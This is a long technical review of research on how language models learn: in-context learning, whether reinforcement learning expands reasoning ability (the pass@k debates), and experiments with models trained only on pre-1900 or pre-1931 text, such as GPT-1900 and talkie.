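The advantage $A(s,a)$ estimates how much more reward action $a$ leads to in situation $s$ than the recorded player's usual behaviour there. The constant $\eta$ controls how strongly the weights favour good actions. With $\eta = 1$, an action with an advantage of 1 counts about seven times as much as one with an advantage of −1. The model still learns by copying, but the rewards determine which actions it copies most. On slot-machine tasks, the model matched the best known methods, and on several navigation and control tasks it often did about as well as a model trained on the optimal actions. However, the method can only reweight actions that a recorded player tried.

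Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*, used reinforcement learning instead of imitation. They applied the deep Q network's learning rule to train Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion weights, on recorded games of Frozen Lake, in which a player crosses a grid without falling into holes. They shuffled the episodes, so the model had no sequence of improvement to copy. With its weights fixed, the model then played on new maps that it could not see, and reached the goal in about 10% of early episodes and 90% of later ones. It also joined parts of two earlier paths into a route that appeared in neither, on ten maps designed to test this.

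Part of the rise from 10% to 90% comes from the test procedure. The model did badly unless it was forced to explore, so the researchers began with random moves and phased them out over the first 20 episodes. To reach the final score, the model still had to use what had happened earlier, because it had no other information about the map. But when it failed, it had usually walked in circles and left part of the map unexplored. Training on reward had taught the model to use its experience, but not how to get the experience it needed.

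### Learning rules inside a network

The work by von Oswald and colleagues on gradient descent, which Byrnes accepts, explains how a frozen network can do a little real learning. Suppose the input contains examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and then a new $x$ whose $y$ the model must predict. If a simple linear model starts with its weights at zero and takes one step of gradient descent on the examples, its prediction is

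$$\hat y = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. Attention, the operation that a transformer uses to combine information from different tokens, can calculate this sum directly in a simplified form. It compares the new $x$ with each earlier $x_i$ and adds up the answers $y_i$ in proportion to the similarity. The model's own weights stay the same, but its output is what a separate model would give after a training step.

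Suppose the two examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), which follow the rule $y = 2x$, and the step size is 0.1. For $x = 3$, the prediction is 3 after one step, 4.5 after two and 5.25 after three, approaching the correct answer of 6. This procedure does learn from examples, but it learns only a single number.

*Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms*, which the discussion of frozen models mentioned briefly, uses a network that rewrites one of its own weight matrices with every example it reads. Only the starting weights come from training. To teach the network not to forget, the researchers show it examples of task A, then examples of task B, and minimise

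$$-\left[\log p(y_A \mid x_A; W_A) + \log p(y_B \mid x_B; W_{AB}) + \log p(y_A \mid x_A; W_{AB})\right]$$

Here $W_A$ is the matrix after task A and $W_{AB}$ is the matrix after both tasks. The first two terms reward learning each task, and the third rewards retaining task A after learning task B. Networks trained without this kind of objective showed what the paper calls in-context catastrophic forgetting, in which the new examples wiped out the old skill.

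This network fits Byrnes's definition of a continual learner on a very small scale, but it did not become one by imitating another learner. The researchers specified what good continual learning should achieve and trained the network on labelled images until it met that goal.

### What research papers leave out

Applying algorithm distillation to science would require the learning histories of scientists. Published papers are closer to the expert records that failed in DeepMind's experiment, because they leave out most of the failed attempts and changes of mind. A model trained on papers can learn what finished research looks like, but it gets little evidence of how a researcher reacts when an idea fails.

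Some scientists have recorded their failed attempts. In *Astronomia Nova* (1609), Johannes Kepler described the orbits he had tried for Mars, including one he abandoned because it disagreed with the observations by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the Moon's width. Historians have argued that Kepler arranged even this account to persuade his readers. Michael Faraday's laboratory diary has more than 16,000 numbered paragraphs and includes many experiments that found nothing. In the Polymath projects, which Gowers started in 2009, mathematicians worked on open problems in public blog comments, so their failed attempts are still online. But such records are rare compared with the millions of papers that report only the outcome.

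Researchers have begun to record more of how experts work. *Structure Liberates* (Mooney, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites projects that recorded scholars' keystrokes as they wrote papers and lawyers' reasoning as they worked through cases. These studies found that experts work in structured, repeated passes, while language models tend to produce a shallow result in one go. Keystrokes are an incomplete record of research because much of the thinking happens before anyone starts to write.

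A model could try to infer the missing steps, but many histories could lead to the same paper. The log loss depends only on the published words, so it does not favor the true history over a plausible invented one.

### Plans reconstructed from finished papers

Mooney and colleagues tried using a language model to invent the missing research histories. For each paper in a large collection, they gave the model summaries of the works that paper cited and asked for a research plan in eight stages, such as gathering evidence, building a framework and forming a hypothesis. In the "hindsight" version, they also gave the model a summary of the finished paper, and it reconstructed a path that could have led there. In the "foresight" version, the model received only the summaries of cited works and proposed a new direction. This produced 60,000 plans of each kind.

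They then trained eight language models, with between 3 and 70 billion weights, to write such plans from the cited works alone. Their input never included the target paper, whichever kind of plan they learned from. Another language model scored their plans from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including novelty, soundness and feasibility. On a sample of 100 plans, it agreed with three human judges about as well as the judges agreed with one another.

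The models that learned from hindsight plans wrote more varied plans than those that learned from foresight plans in all eight cases and on all four measures of diversity, even though the foresight plans were not tied to a known result. Their plans also scored 2.0% higher for quality, but that is only about 0.05 of a point on typical scores of around 2.5. Further training with the judge's scores as a reward also had little effect on quality, raising one model's average from 2.51 to 2.53.

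Mooney and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the diversity result. Each hindsight plan leads towards a real paper, so together the plans reflect the variety of human research. All the foresight plans are one model's proposals for a good next step, and training on them reinforces that model's tendencies. The diversity result resembles the chess result in which imitation worked better with diverse data. It supports using human results in training, even when a machine has to invent the steps that lead to them.

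Mooney and colleagues tested whether the plans were useful by giving them to a coding agent, which had to write a working program and a short paper. Hindsight plans did best again, this time on whether the code ran, how well the work used earlier research and how useful it was. But the test covered only five sets of cited papers, all in computer science. A language model again did the scoring, and nobody checked whether any of the projects had discovered something.

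The hindsight plans can also rely on results that researchers could not have known at the start, a weakness that the scores do not measure. One plan, for a small network that recognises features of faces, chooses its dataset so that the results can be compared with a claimed accuracy of 91.24%. It also takes its targets for the network's size from the paper's claims. Researchers starting the project would have tried designs that turned out too large or too inaccurate, and learned from those failures what to change. A model that learns from a plan that already contains the answer gets no practice in responding to such failures.

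## Experiments on what reward training adds

Reward training makes language models much better at mathematics and programming. A trained model may have gained a new ability, or it may now do reliably what it used to do only occasionally. A test with one attempt per problem can't distinguish these cases, so many experiments since 2025 have given models hundreds of attempts at each problem, before and after reward training.

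### Many attempts at one problem

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Researchers don't know $p$, so they sample $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and estimate

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain no correct one. If a model makes 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, and $k$ is 5, then 56 of the 252 possible groups contain no correct attempt, so the estimate is $1 - 56/252$, or about 0.78. Putting the observed rate of 2 in 10 into the first formula would give 0.67, but this method gives estimates that are too low on average.

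Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each problem on a test in a single attempt. It scores 1% at $k=1$ and about 92% at $k=256$. Reward training turns it into a model that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, so it scores 60% at both. The trained model is far better when only one attempt is allowed, but the base model overtakes it at 92 attempts. A model's capability boundary is the set of problems it can solve at least once given enough attempts, and training has shrunk that set in this example.

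### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The mathematics models had between 7 and 32 billion weights. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem ($k=1$), but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, the largest base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at $k=128$. In the researchers' own training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

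Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes existing ways of reasoning more frequent but does not create new ones. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved. They also measured how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model, and found that they resembled answers the base model was likely to write. However, they checked only two problems this way, which is weak support for a claim about reasoning in general.

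Imitation did better in the same study. A model trained to copy the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, outscored its base model at every $k$. This shows that a small model can gain abilities by imitating a stronger one. But DeepSeek-R1 had itself learned to reason largely through RL, so the result does not show that imitation can replace reward.

### Longer training and stricter tests

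Yue and colleagues left open whether more RL would change the result. In ProRL, a 2025 project, Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science questions and logic puzzles. They periodically reset the reference model so that the drift penalty didn't keep the trained model close to its starting point. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the capability boundary kept expanding on some difficult programming tasks and on some tasks unlike those used in training, but levelled off on others.

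Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, questioned whether the curves cross. Estimates of pass@k at neighbouring values of $k$ use the same attempts, so separate error bars at each $k$ cannot establish a crossing. Yang's test compares two models on the same problems and requires statistical evidence that the trained model is ahead at some small $k$ and behind at a larger one. Only one of nine public models passed, and it failed after Yang corrected for the number of tests. The nine included four that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence. However, the test often misses a small loss with only 1,000 problems. For one of the models, Yang estimated a 14% chance of detecting a real crossing.

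Limits on answer length also distort the comparison. Base models tend to write longer answers, and an answer that the limit cuts off counts as wrong. A limit of about 8,000 tokens cut off 30.6% of one starting model's answers and 12.2% of its reward-trained version's. On the same 1,000 problems, the curves did not cross at this limit but appeared to cross at 16,000 tokens. The crossing passed Yang's test only at 32,000 tokens.

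Yang then collected 1,060 contest problems, removed any overlap with the other problem sets in the study, and used the longest limit. Two models with 1.5 billion weights, including ProRL's, fell behind their starting model between about 10 and 60 attempts. ProRL's model was 11.4 points ahead at one attempt and 2.1 points behind at 128. Two models with 7 billion weights showed no clear loss. Size may explain the difference, but the training methods differed too. In the models from Yue and colleagues' study, the estimated loss at 128 attempts was 2.5 points for 7 billion weights, 1.7 for 14 billion and 2.1 for 32 billion, so it did not shrink steadily with size.

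### How training can make a problem harder

Two AIME 2024 problems show how uneven the effects of training can be. The starting model solved each of them in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL training, the model solved one problem in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none.

The other small model in Yang's contest test failed all 128 attempts at each of 33 problems that its starting model had solved, and it solved about 12 that its starting model had not. Some of these changes are luck, since a model that solves a problem once in 128 attempts on average will fail 128 times in a row more than a third of the time. But luck doesn't explain all the losses. In an earlier test of ProRL's model, 13 of 22 lost problems remained unsolved after 4,352 attempts each.

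The trained models finished over 99% of their answers on the lost problems, so they were not running out of space, and more than half the time they gave the same wrong result. On one geometry problem, ProRL's model worked out the correction that the right answer needed, then wrote that its first calculation was perhaps correct and went back to it. When Yang gave this model the first 4,096 tokens of correct solutions to some of the lost problems, it reached the right answer only 17% of the time.

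*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes that reward training helps when the model's most common answer is right and does harm when the right answer is present but less common. This is based on one family of models and two mathematics tests. Sampling at a low temperature has the same advantage and risk.

Part of the damage comes from training for too long. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with eight attempts per problem in each round. If at least one of the eight is correct, the model will almost certainly solve that problem within 256 attempts, so more training on it can barely raise pass@256 but still makes the model's answers less varied. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, average pass@1 on two difficult tests rose from 37.3% to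 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Pass@256 can fall even when a model learns to solve new problems. Chen and colleagues tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that some became solvable early in training. The model stopped solving a larger number of other problems, so the average fell despite this gain.

### Problems out of reach at the start

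In another experiment, Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. They gave correct attempts a reward of +1 and failed ones −1, so the model could learn to avoid failed attempts even when none had succeeded. This training raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. But eight failures do not show that a model cannot solve a problem, since a model that solves it 5% of the time will fail eight times in a row about two-thirds of the time.

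In 2025, Yiyou Sun and colleagues built families of artificial programming problems that a model failed to solve however many attempts they gave it. They then trained the model on these problems, at first rewarding it for partial success. After a long period with almost no complete solutions, its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100% on some families. It could also solve new problems that recombined what it had learned, but it did poorly on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

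In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) combined reinforcement learning with a little imitation learning. They gave each of five models 256 attempts at every training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts the model needed. For each model, they chose ten problems that it solved only rarely and ten that it had just failed to solve. A teacher supplied worked reasoning for these 20 problems, and the model learned to imitate it before training with GRPO on a wider set of problems. They repeated this cycle three times.

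Average pass@256 on three mathematics tests rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The five starting models failed all 256 attempts at a problem in 538 cases, and the trained models solved 226 of these. Judging from the totals, the trained models failed about 38 problems that the starting models had solved. Chance would produce both gains and losses, so such a large imbalance is good evidence of a real change.

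The cause of the change is harder to determine. The main comparison can't separate the effects of imitation and reward because it includes no model that learned from the teacher without RL. Some starting scores are also suspiciously low. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 solved only 16.7% of AIME 2024 problems within 256 attempts, although DeepSeek reports 86% with a single attempt. The test setup probably cut off many of its long answers. If so, some of the improvement may come from learning to finish before the cutoff.

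### New combinations of known skills

Lifan Yuan and colleagues tested in 2025 whether RL can teach a model to combine skills it already has. They invented functions that transform strings of letters, so the model could not have seen combinations of them in its original training text. They taught the model what each function does, then hid the definitions and rewarded it for correctly applying one function to the output of another. The model learned to handle new pairs of functions and longer chains than any in its reward training. Imitation training on the same kind of problem did not have this effect.

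Tool use gives a more realistic test. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that could search a small set of paragraphs before answering. Its measure, PASS@(k,T), is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds when each attempt may include up to $T$ searches. A question about the nationality of a film's director normally takes two searches, because the model must find the director's name before looking up the nationality.

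In Zhai and colleagues' results, repeated attempts with one search often replace the second search, although they argue that no number of attempts can. With 64 attempts at 100 such questions, the base model solved 76 using up to two searches and 67 using only one, presumably because it sometimes remembered or guessed the missing fact.

Researchers trained one copy of a 7-billion-weight model by GRPO on 200 questions and another to imitate expert searches for the same questions. With 64 attempts and up to five searches, the reward-trained copy solved five two-step questions that the base model had missed and failed on one it had solved. The imitation-trained copy gained three and lost seven. At a single attempt, the base model was slightly ahead of the reward-trained copy, 36.3% to 33.5%. The gain from reward training therefore appeared only with repeated attempts, which is the opposite of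 what Yue and colleagues found.

With only six changes, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. The evidence that reward beat imitation is stronger. Of the ten questions that only one of the two models solved, the reward-trained copy solved nine and the imitator solved one. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

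Zhai and colleagues think RL achieved this by making the base model use its more useful strategies more often. On the five newly solved questions, the base model usually found the right first paragraph but did not use it to make a good second search. The reward-trained model made nearly the same first search, but then copied out the name it needed and searched for that.

### Imitation and reward on the same problems

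Yang also compared the two methods, with the opposite result. Yang trained four copies of a 1.5-billion-weight model with GRPO on 8,000 mathematics problems, and trained another copy to imitate worked solutions to 1,405 of them. On 3,000 new problems, reward training gave the larger gain with one attempt per problem: one of the GRPO copies improved by 23 points and the imitator by 12. By about 200 attempts, however, all four GRPO copies had fallen behind the base model. At 4,096 attempts, they had solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model, and the imitator had solved 24 more.

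These late differences amount to less than 1% of the problems. At 4,096 attempts, the reward-trained models' deficits are within the margin of error, but the imitator's lead exceeds it. The imitator also had more information about each of its problems, since it saw worked solutions.

Imitation probably did well in Yang's study and badly in Zhai's because Yang's demonstrations were more varied. Zhai and colleagues generated their expert searches from a fixed template, and the imitator learned to search narrowly. In 64 attempts at a question, it tried about 15 different sequences of searches, compared with 40 for the base model and 46 for the reward-trained copy. Yang's imitator learned from worked solutions to more than a thousand different problems. It gave fewer distinct answers than the base model, but about twice as many as the reward-trained copies. Imitation also worked better with varied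 examples in the experiments on chess and research plans.

### What changes inside the model

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-weight model answered wrongly before RL and correctly afterwards. When they sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once, and 23.5% of its attempts were correct, so these problems were never far out of its reach. The result is good evidence that RL made the model more reliable at school mathematics, but we can learn little from it about problems the base model almost never solves.

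Much of the early improvement in a related model came from learning the answer format. The reward required the answer to appear inside a marker, which the base model often left out. A short period of RL raised accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5% when the marker was required, but only from 27.5% to 30.8% when correct answers counted with or without it.

To see what RL had changed inside the model, Du and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often recognise. RL had mostly strengthened features for layout, such as paragraph breaks and the symbols around formulas. Strengthening these features in the base model, without any RL, raised its accuracy under the strict rule to 19.2%.

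Longer training improved the answers as well as their format. After another 2,000 steps, accuracy without the format requirement was 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the base model. Du and colleagues also showed a base model a few worked examples in its input. On school problems this raised its score from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost the 76.0% that RL achieved. On harder problems the examples raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, about a third of the gain from RL, which reached 61.4%.

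### Lucky guesses and familiar problems

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would have about a 23% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts, and about a 64% chance in 1,024 attempts. Pass@k at large k can therefore include correct answers reached without valid reasoning.

Yue and colleagues checked by hand whether the base model's correct answers came from guessing. They found at least one correct chain of thought for 24 of 25 school problems that the model solved less than 5% of the time, and for five of six similarly difficult AIME problems, excluding one unclear case. Their programming results are also hard to explain by guessing, because a program has to pass a set of tests. Guessing is therefore unlikely to account for the overall pattern, though it may matter for the hardest contest problems. Xumeng Wen and colleagues proposed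 counting an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct, and argued that RLVR does improve reasoning by that measure.

The base model may also have seen the test before. Pan and colleagues list such contamination among the main weaknesses of reasoning tests. Mingqi Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of the text of each problem in MATH-500, a common test, and it completed the rest word for word about half the time. Most of the experiments described here use Qwen models. If a base model gets an old contest problem right once in 256 attempts, it may be remembering a published solution, and its capability boundary on new problems would then be smaller than it looks.

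### When the chance is tiny

Pass@k loses its meaning with unlimited attempts, because a language model gives some probability to almost any text and so could eventually produce almost any solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even choosing tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution. With a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens, the chance of producing a particular 500-token proof this way is about 1 in $10^{2557}$ per attempt, which is too small to count as an ability to prove the theorem.

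A capability boundary therefore makes sense only for a stated number of attempts. If a model solves a problem once in a billion attempts and each attempt costs one cent, a solution costs about 10 million dollars on average. Training that raises the success rate to 1% cuts this to one dollar. In practice, the model can now solve a problem it couldn't solve before, although the training could also be described as making an existing ability more reliable. The mathematical results on coverage suggest that ordinary RL would have great difficulty producing this increase by training on that problem alone with a pass-or-fail reward, though adding easier problems might help.

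Experiments cannot measure such small chances directly. If a model fails all 256 attempts, its success rate is probably below about 1.2%, but it could be one in a thousand or one in a billion. Yang points out that a rate of one in a thousand would give a 98% chance of success within 4,096 attempts, while one in 100,000 would give only 4%. Most models with either rate would fail all of the first 256 attempts.

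### From contest problems to research

Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, and some of the RL runs lasted only 100 steps. Leading AI companies train much larger models with much more RL, and they rarely publish what those models could do before RL. Nobody outside the companies can take a million samples from the base model behind a recent proof to see whether it would have found the same argument. The small-model results show that RL can improve a score while adding few new solutions, but not how often this happens in the largest systems.

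Pass@k also relies on an answer key to pick out a single correct attempt among 256, and a researcher may have no equivalent. In mathematics, a proof checker can identify a correct solution to an open problem, so a base model that rarely succeeds could still be useful. In drug research, each of the 256 candidates might need its own experiment, so a model that ranks the right one first would be far more useful than one that includes it somewhere on the list.

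Research takes many steps, which makes the difference between creating an ability and strengthening one even less clear. In the earlier example of a six-step proof, testing single steps would show only that the model had become more reliable, but the complete proof went from practically unreachable to easy to find. Contest problems are too short to show how far this effect can go. They also cannot show whether a model would invent a concept that people lack, because people have already solved them with existing concepts.

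## Experiments with models trained only on older text

Several researchers have trained models only on text from before a famous discovery, then tested whether the models could make the discovery themselves. They did this because contest problems can't test whether a model would invent a new concept, and open research problems often have no known answer to compare with.

### The 1911 test

In the Indian Institute of Science's *Fireside Chat*, a public conversation in February 2026, Hassabis proposed training an AI system on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity. Einstein completed this theory, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time, in 1915. Hassabis said that current systems clearly couldn't pass the test and that a system that could was still a few years away.

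Asking a current model to derive relativity would prove little, because it has read many explanations of the theory. One alternative is to disguise the question, as Mishra, Sahu and colleagues did in *AInstein* by rewriting landmark discoveries as puzzles without the usual technical terms. In an experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a modern model with 20 billion weights had to pick which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the existing theory. It was right 87% of the time with the real names and 48% of the time, no better than guessing, with neutral labels. But the neutral labels failed to disguise relativity, which the model got right every time because the expression $(1-v^2)^{-1/2}$ identifies the theory.

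Another option is to tell a modern model to pretend it is 1911. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, warn that this doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly connected to the question. Leaving later text out of training avoids both problems, as long as none is included by accident.

The cutoff year also determines how much is left to discover. By 1911 special relativity was six years old, and Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same effects within a small region. A model trained on German physics journals would start with that idea. It could also check a new theory of gravity against Mercury's orbit, which astronomers knew turned about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory could explain. Einstein's finished theory gave that number.

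Huxiu's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026), a Chinese commentary, discusses a harder version in which the text stops in 1901 and the model has to find special relativity. It argues that a language model would fail because it judges ideas by the standards of its training text, and so would never question the assumption that time is the same for everyone. But Ernst Mach had already attacked absolute time in 1883, and Henri Poincaré argued in 1898 that people have no direct sense of whether two distant events happen at once. The model could therefore find the doubt in its training text, though it would have to recognise that a few unusual passages mattered more than thousands of conventional ones.

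### Machina Mirabilis

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has made the most direct attempt at such a test with a project called Machina Mirabilis. He wanted a model with no twentieth-century knowledge to arrive at quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. The project mostly failed but produced a few interesting answers, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on a feature in *Nature*.

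The underlying model, GPT-1900, has 3.29 billion weights. Hla trained it in four stages:

| Stage | What the model learned from | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | About 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900 | Imitation |
| Physics training | Old physics texts | Imitation |
| Supervised stage | Example conversations, 32,489 in one version | Imitation |
| Contradiction training | Its own scored answers to physics problems | Reward |

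In the last stage, Hla gave the model observations that conflict with nineteenth-century physics, and it had to work out why the old theory fails. Hla's model card for this stage, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, lists the photoelectric effect, radioactive decay and blackbody radiation (the glow of hot objects) as examples. Hla trained the model with REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method. To prompt it towards general relativity, Hla also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift.

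The photoelectric effect produced the most promising answer. When light shines on a metal, it can knock out electrons. If light is a wave, brighter light should throw them out faster. Instead, brighter light releases more electrons at the same top speed, and light below a certain frequency releases none. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light delivers energy in packets:

$$K_{\max} = h\nu - W$$

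Here $K_{\max}$ is the maximum energy of an electron leaving the metal, $\nu$ is the frequency of the light, $h$ is Planck's constant, and $W$ is the energy an electron needs to escape. Hla's model generated the idea that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which Zhang Jiaxin considers close to Einstein's idea.

The answer is less original than it sounds. George Stokes had explained X-rays in 1897 as a succession of independent pulses in the ether, so the model could have applied his idea to a new problem. Discoveries sometimes begin this way, but the pulses alone don't explain why violet light throws electrons out faster than red light. Zhang reports that the model usually repeated the language of old texts without understanding how the phenomena were related.

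In the card, Hla reports a score of 0.58 for the reward-trained model on the physics problems, but doesn't explain the scale or give the score of the supervised model that the training started from. Readers therefore can't tell from the 0.58 how much reward added to imitation. Hla has released the test problems and models from the earlier stages, so other researchers could run the missing comparison.

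The score probably also overstates the model's ability, because it comes from step 385, the point in training where the model did best on the evaluation. Hla's mhla account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists at least a dozen reward-trained versions from February and March 2026, and the card recommends a later one, v11, as the best. Choosing the best of many noisy scores makes progress look larger than it is. If 20 equally good models had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best would typically score about 0.09 above their true level.

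### Later knowledge in the training

Some of GPT-1900's training text was more recent than its name suggests. Hla describes *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* as the foundation for the physics models, and its physics training used texts from up to 1905. That period includes Max Planck's 1900 proposal that hot objects exchange energy in fixed amounts, which is a large part of the answer to the blackbody problem. Hla also made a separate series of models, including *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, whose physics training used only texts from before 1900.

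*GPT-1905*, another of Hla's models, could help measure how much the text from those five years helps. It is the same size as GPT-1900, but its training text runs up to 1905, so it includes Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron but not special relativity. The comparison would be imperfect because GPT-1905 also trained on nearly twice as much text, about 40 billion tokens.

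The supervised stage also brought in a modern influence. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Language Model from 1913* that Hla used answers that modern language models had written freely. They don't show that these answers revealed any quantum theory. But a modern model writing as a Victorian physicist has been trained on text that shows which Victorian ideas turned out to be right, so its answers may favour those ideas without mentioning any later discoveries.

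Reward can leak knowledge in a similar way. A grader has to know the right explanation of the photoelectric effect to reward it. Each score then gives the model a little information about the answer, and over hundreds of training steps this can add up to a strong hint. Rewards based on experiments also favor correct theories, but they don't require anyone to know the correct theory in advance. Even a grader who rewards only clear reasoning about contradictions teaches the model to expect that the old physics is wrong. Physicists in 1900 didn't know which of their unexplained results would overturn a theory and which had ordinary causes.

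### A model from 1930

A larger project, talkie, addresses broader questions about what a model can do beyond its training text. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and scientific journals. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same architecture and amount of computation. Both models can be downloaded from the talkie-lm page on Hugging Face.

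The twin did better than talkie on average in standard tests. Removing questions that a person in 1930 couldn't have answered roughly halved the gap, and the two models did similarly well on language understanding and numeracy. Part of the remaining gap probably comes from the many mistakes made by the software that converts scans of old documents into text. In a controlled experiment, models trained on such transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. The twin therefore differs from talkie in the quality of its training text as well as in its knowledge of the world after 1930.

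To see how well talkie anticipated later events, Levine and colleagues gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and measured its surprise:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\sum_t \ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}{\ln 2 \times \text{length in bytes}}$$

This is the log loss from training, adjusted for the length of the text. At 1.0 bit per byte, a 100-byte description has a probability of $2^{-100}$. At 1.2 bits per byte, it is about a million times less probable.

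Surprise rose after the cut-off, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. It may have been lower for the 1930s because events of that decade involve more people, places and technologies that already appeared in talkie's training text, so the pattern doesn't establish that talkie could predict the near future better than the distant future. The rise itself is also hard to interpret. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of a classical Chinese model whose text stops in 1840, found that surprise at accounts of later years increased in models trained on older text, whether or not their text stopped in 1840.

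### Learning Python from a few examples

Levine and colleagues also tested whether a model that had never read about digital computers could learn to program. They put several Python functions in the model's input, asked it to write a new one, and gave it 100 attempts at each problem. The test resembles the linear algebra thought experiment because the model has to learn unfamiliar concepts from its input while its weights stay fixed.

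The old-text models solved far fewer problems than the modern ones, though they improved slowly with size. In the most impressive success, the input contained a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoder by copying that function and changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but a model that copies the nearest example with small random changes could also find this answer within 100 attempts. All the other correct solutions were similarly small changes to an example, or one-line programs.

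This is what Byrnes would expect, but it's only weak evidence for his view. Talkie is a small model by current standards, and a few sample functions contain much less explanation than a textbook. The comparison with the modern models also gives little evidence about learning from the input, because the modern models had already seen Python during training. An invented programming language that none of the models had seen would make a fairer test.

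Levine and colleagues planned a summer 2026 release for a much larger model, about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. They don't appear to have released it. In September, Yakura and colleagues still described talkie, which has 13 billion weights, as one of the largest models of its kind.

### How to measure leakage

Talkie's answers also sometimes include facts from after its training cutoff. When someone asked who was president of the United States in 1936, it gave Franklin Roosevelt's name and listed some of his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-weight version can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can get into the training text through a modern book with the wrong date in a library catalogue, or through a recent introduction to an old book.

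The training that turned talkie into a chatbot also introduced modern habits. Levine and colleagues began with examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopaedias. They then had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rate talkie's answers, and trained talkie to get higher ratings. Training on these ratings led an earlier, smaller version to write in listicles, a modern style, even though the judge supplied no text for it to imitate.

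Luo and colleagues tried to prevent leakage of this kind in TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights and a cut-off of 1913. They trained it on 54 billion tokens of English for about two and a half passes. In the supervised stage, they allowed an answer only if its words, apart from a short list of function words such as "the", came from an old source passage. A modern model wrote some of the questions, but it couldn't add vocabulary to the answers.

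They then tested several models on historical events from Wikipedia's timelines. Each question described an event and asked the model to explain it and give the year. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite graded the answers. On the looser of two standards, a correct answer had to add accurate information to the description but could get the year wrong:

| Model | Cut-off | Events before the cut-off | Events after the cut-off |
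|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| talkie | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |

Low figures in the last column can understate leakage, because a model that forgets most of what it has read will also forget most of what leaked. If each model recalls leaked events as often as legitimate ones, talkie's training text covers about 1.7% of the later events ($0.9/53.3$) and TypewriterLM's covers about 3%. These estimates are very rough because they rest on fewer than ten recalled events for each model, but they suggest that the weaker models' low raw figures come partly from poor recall.

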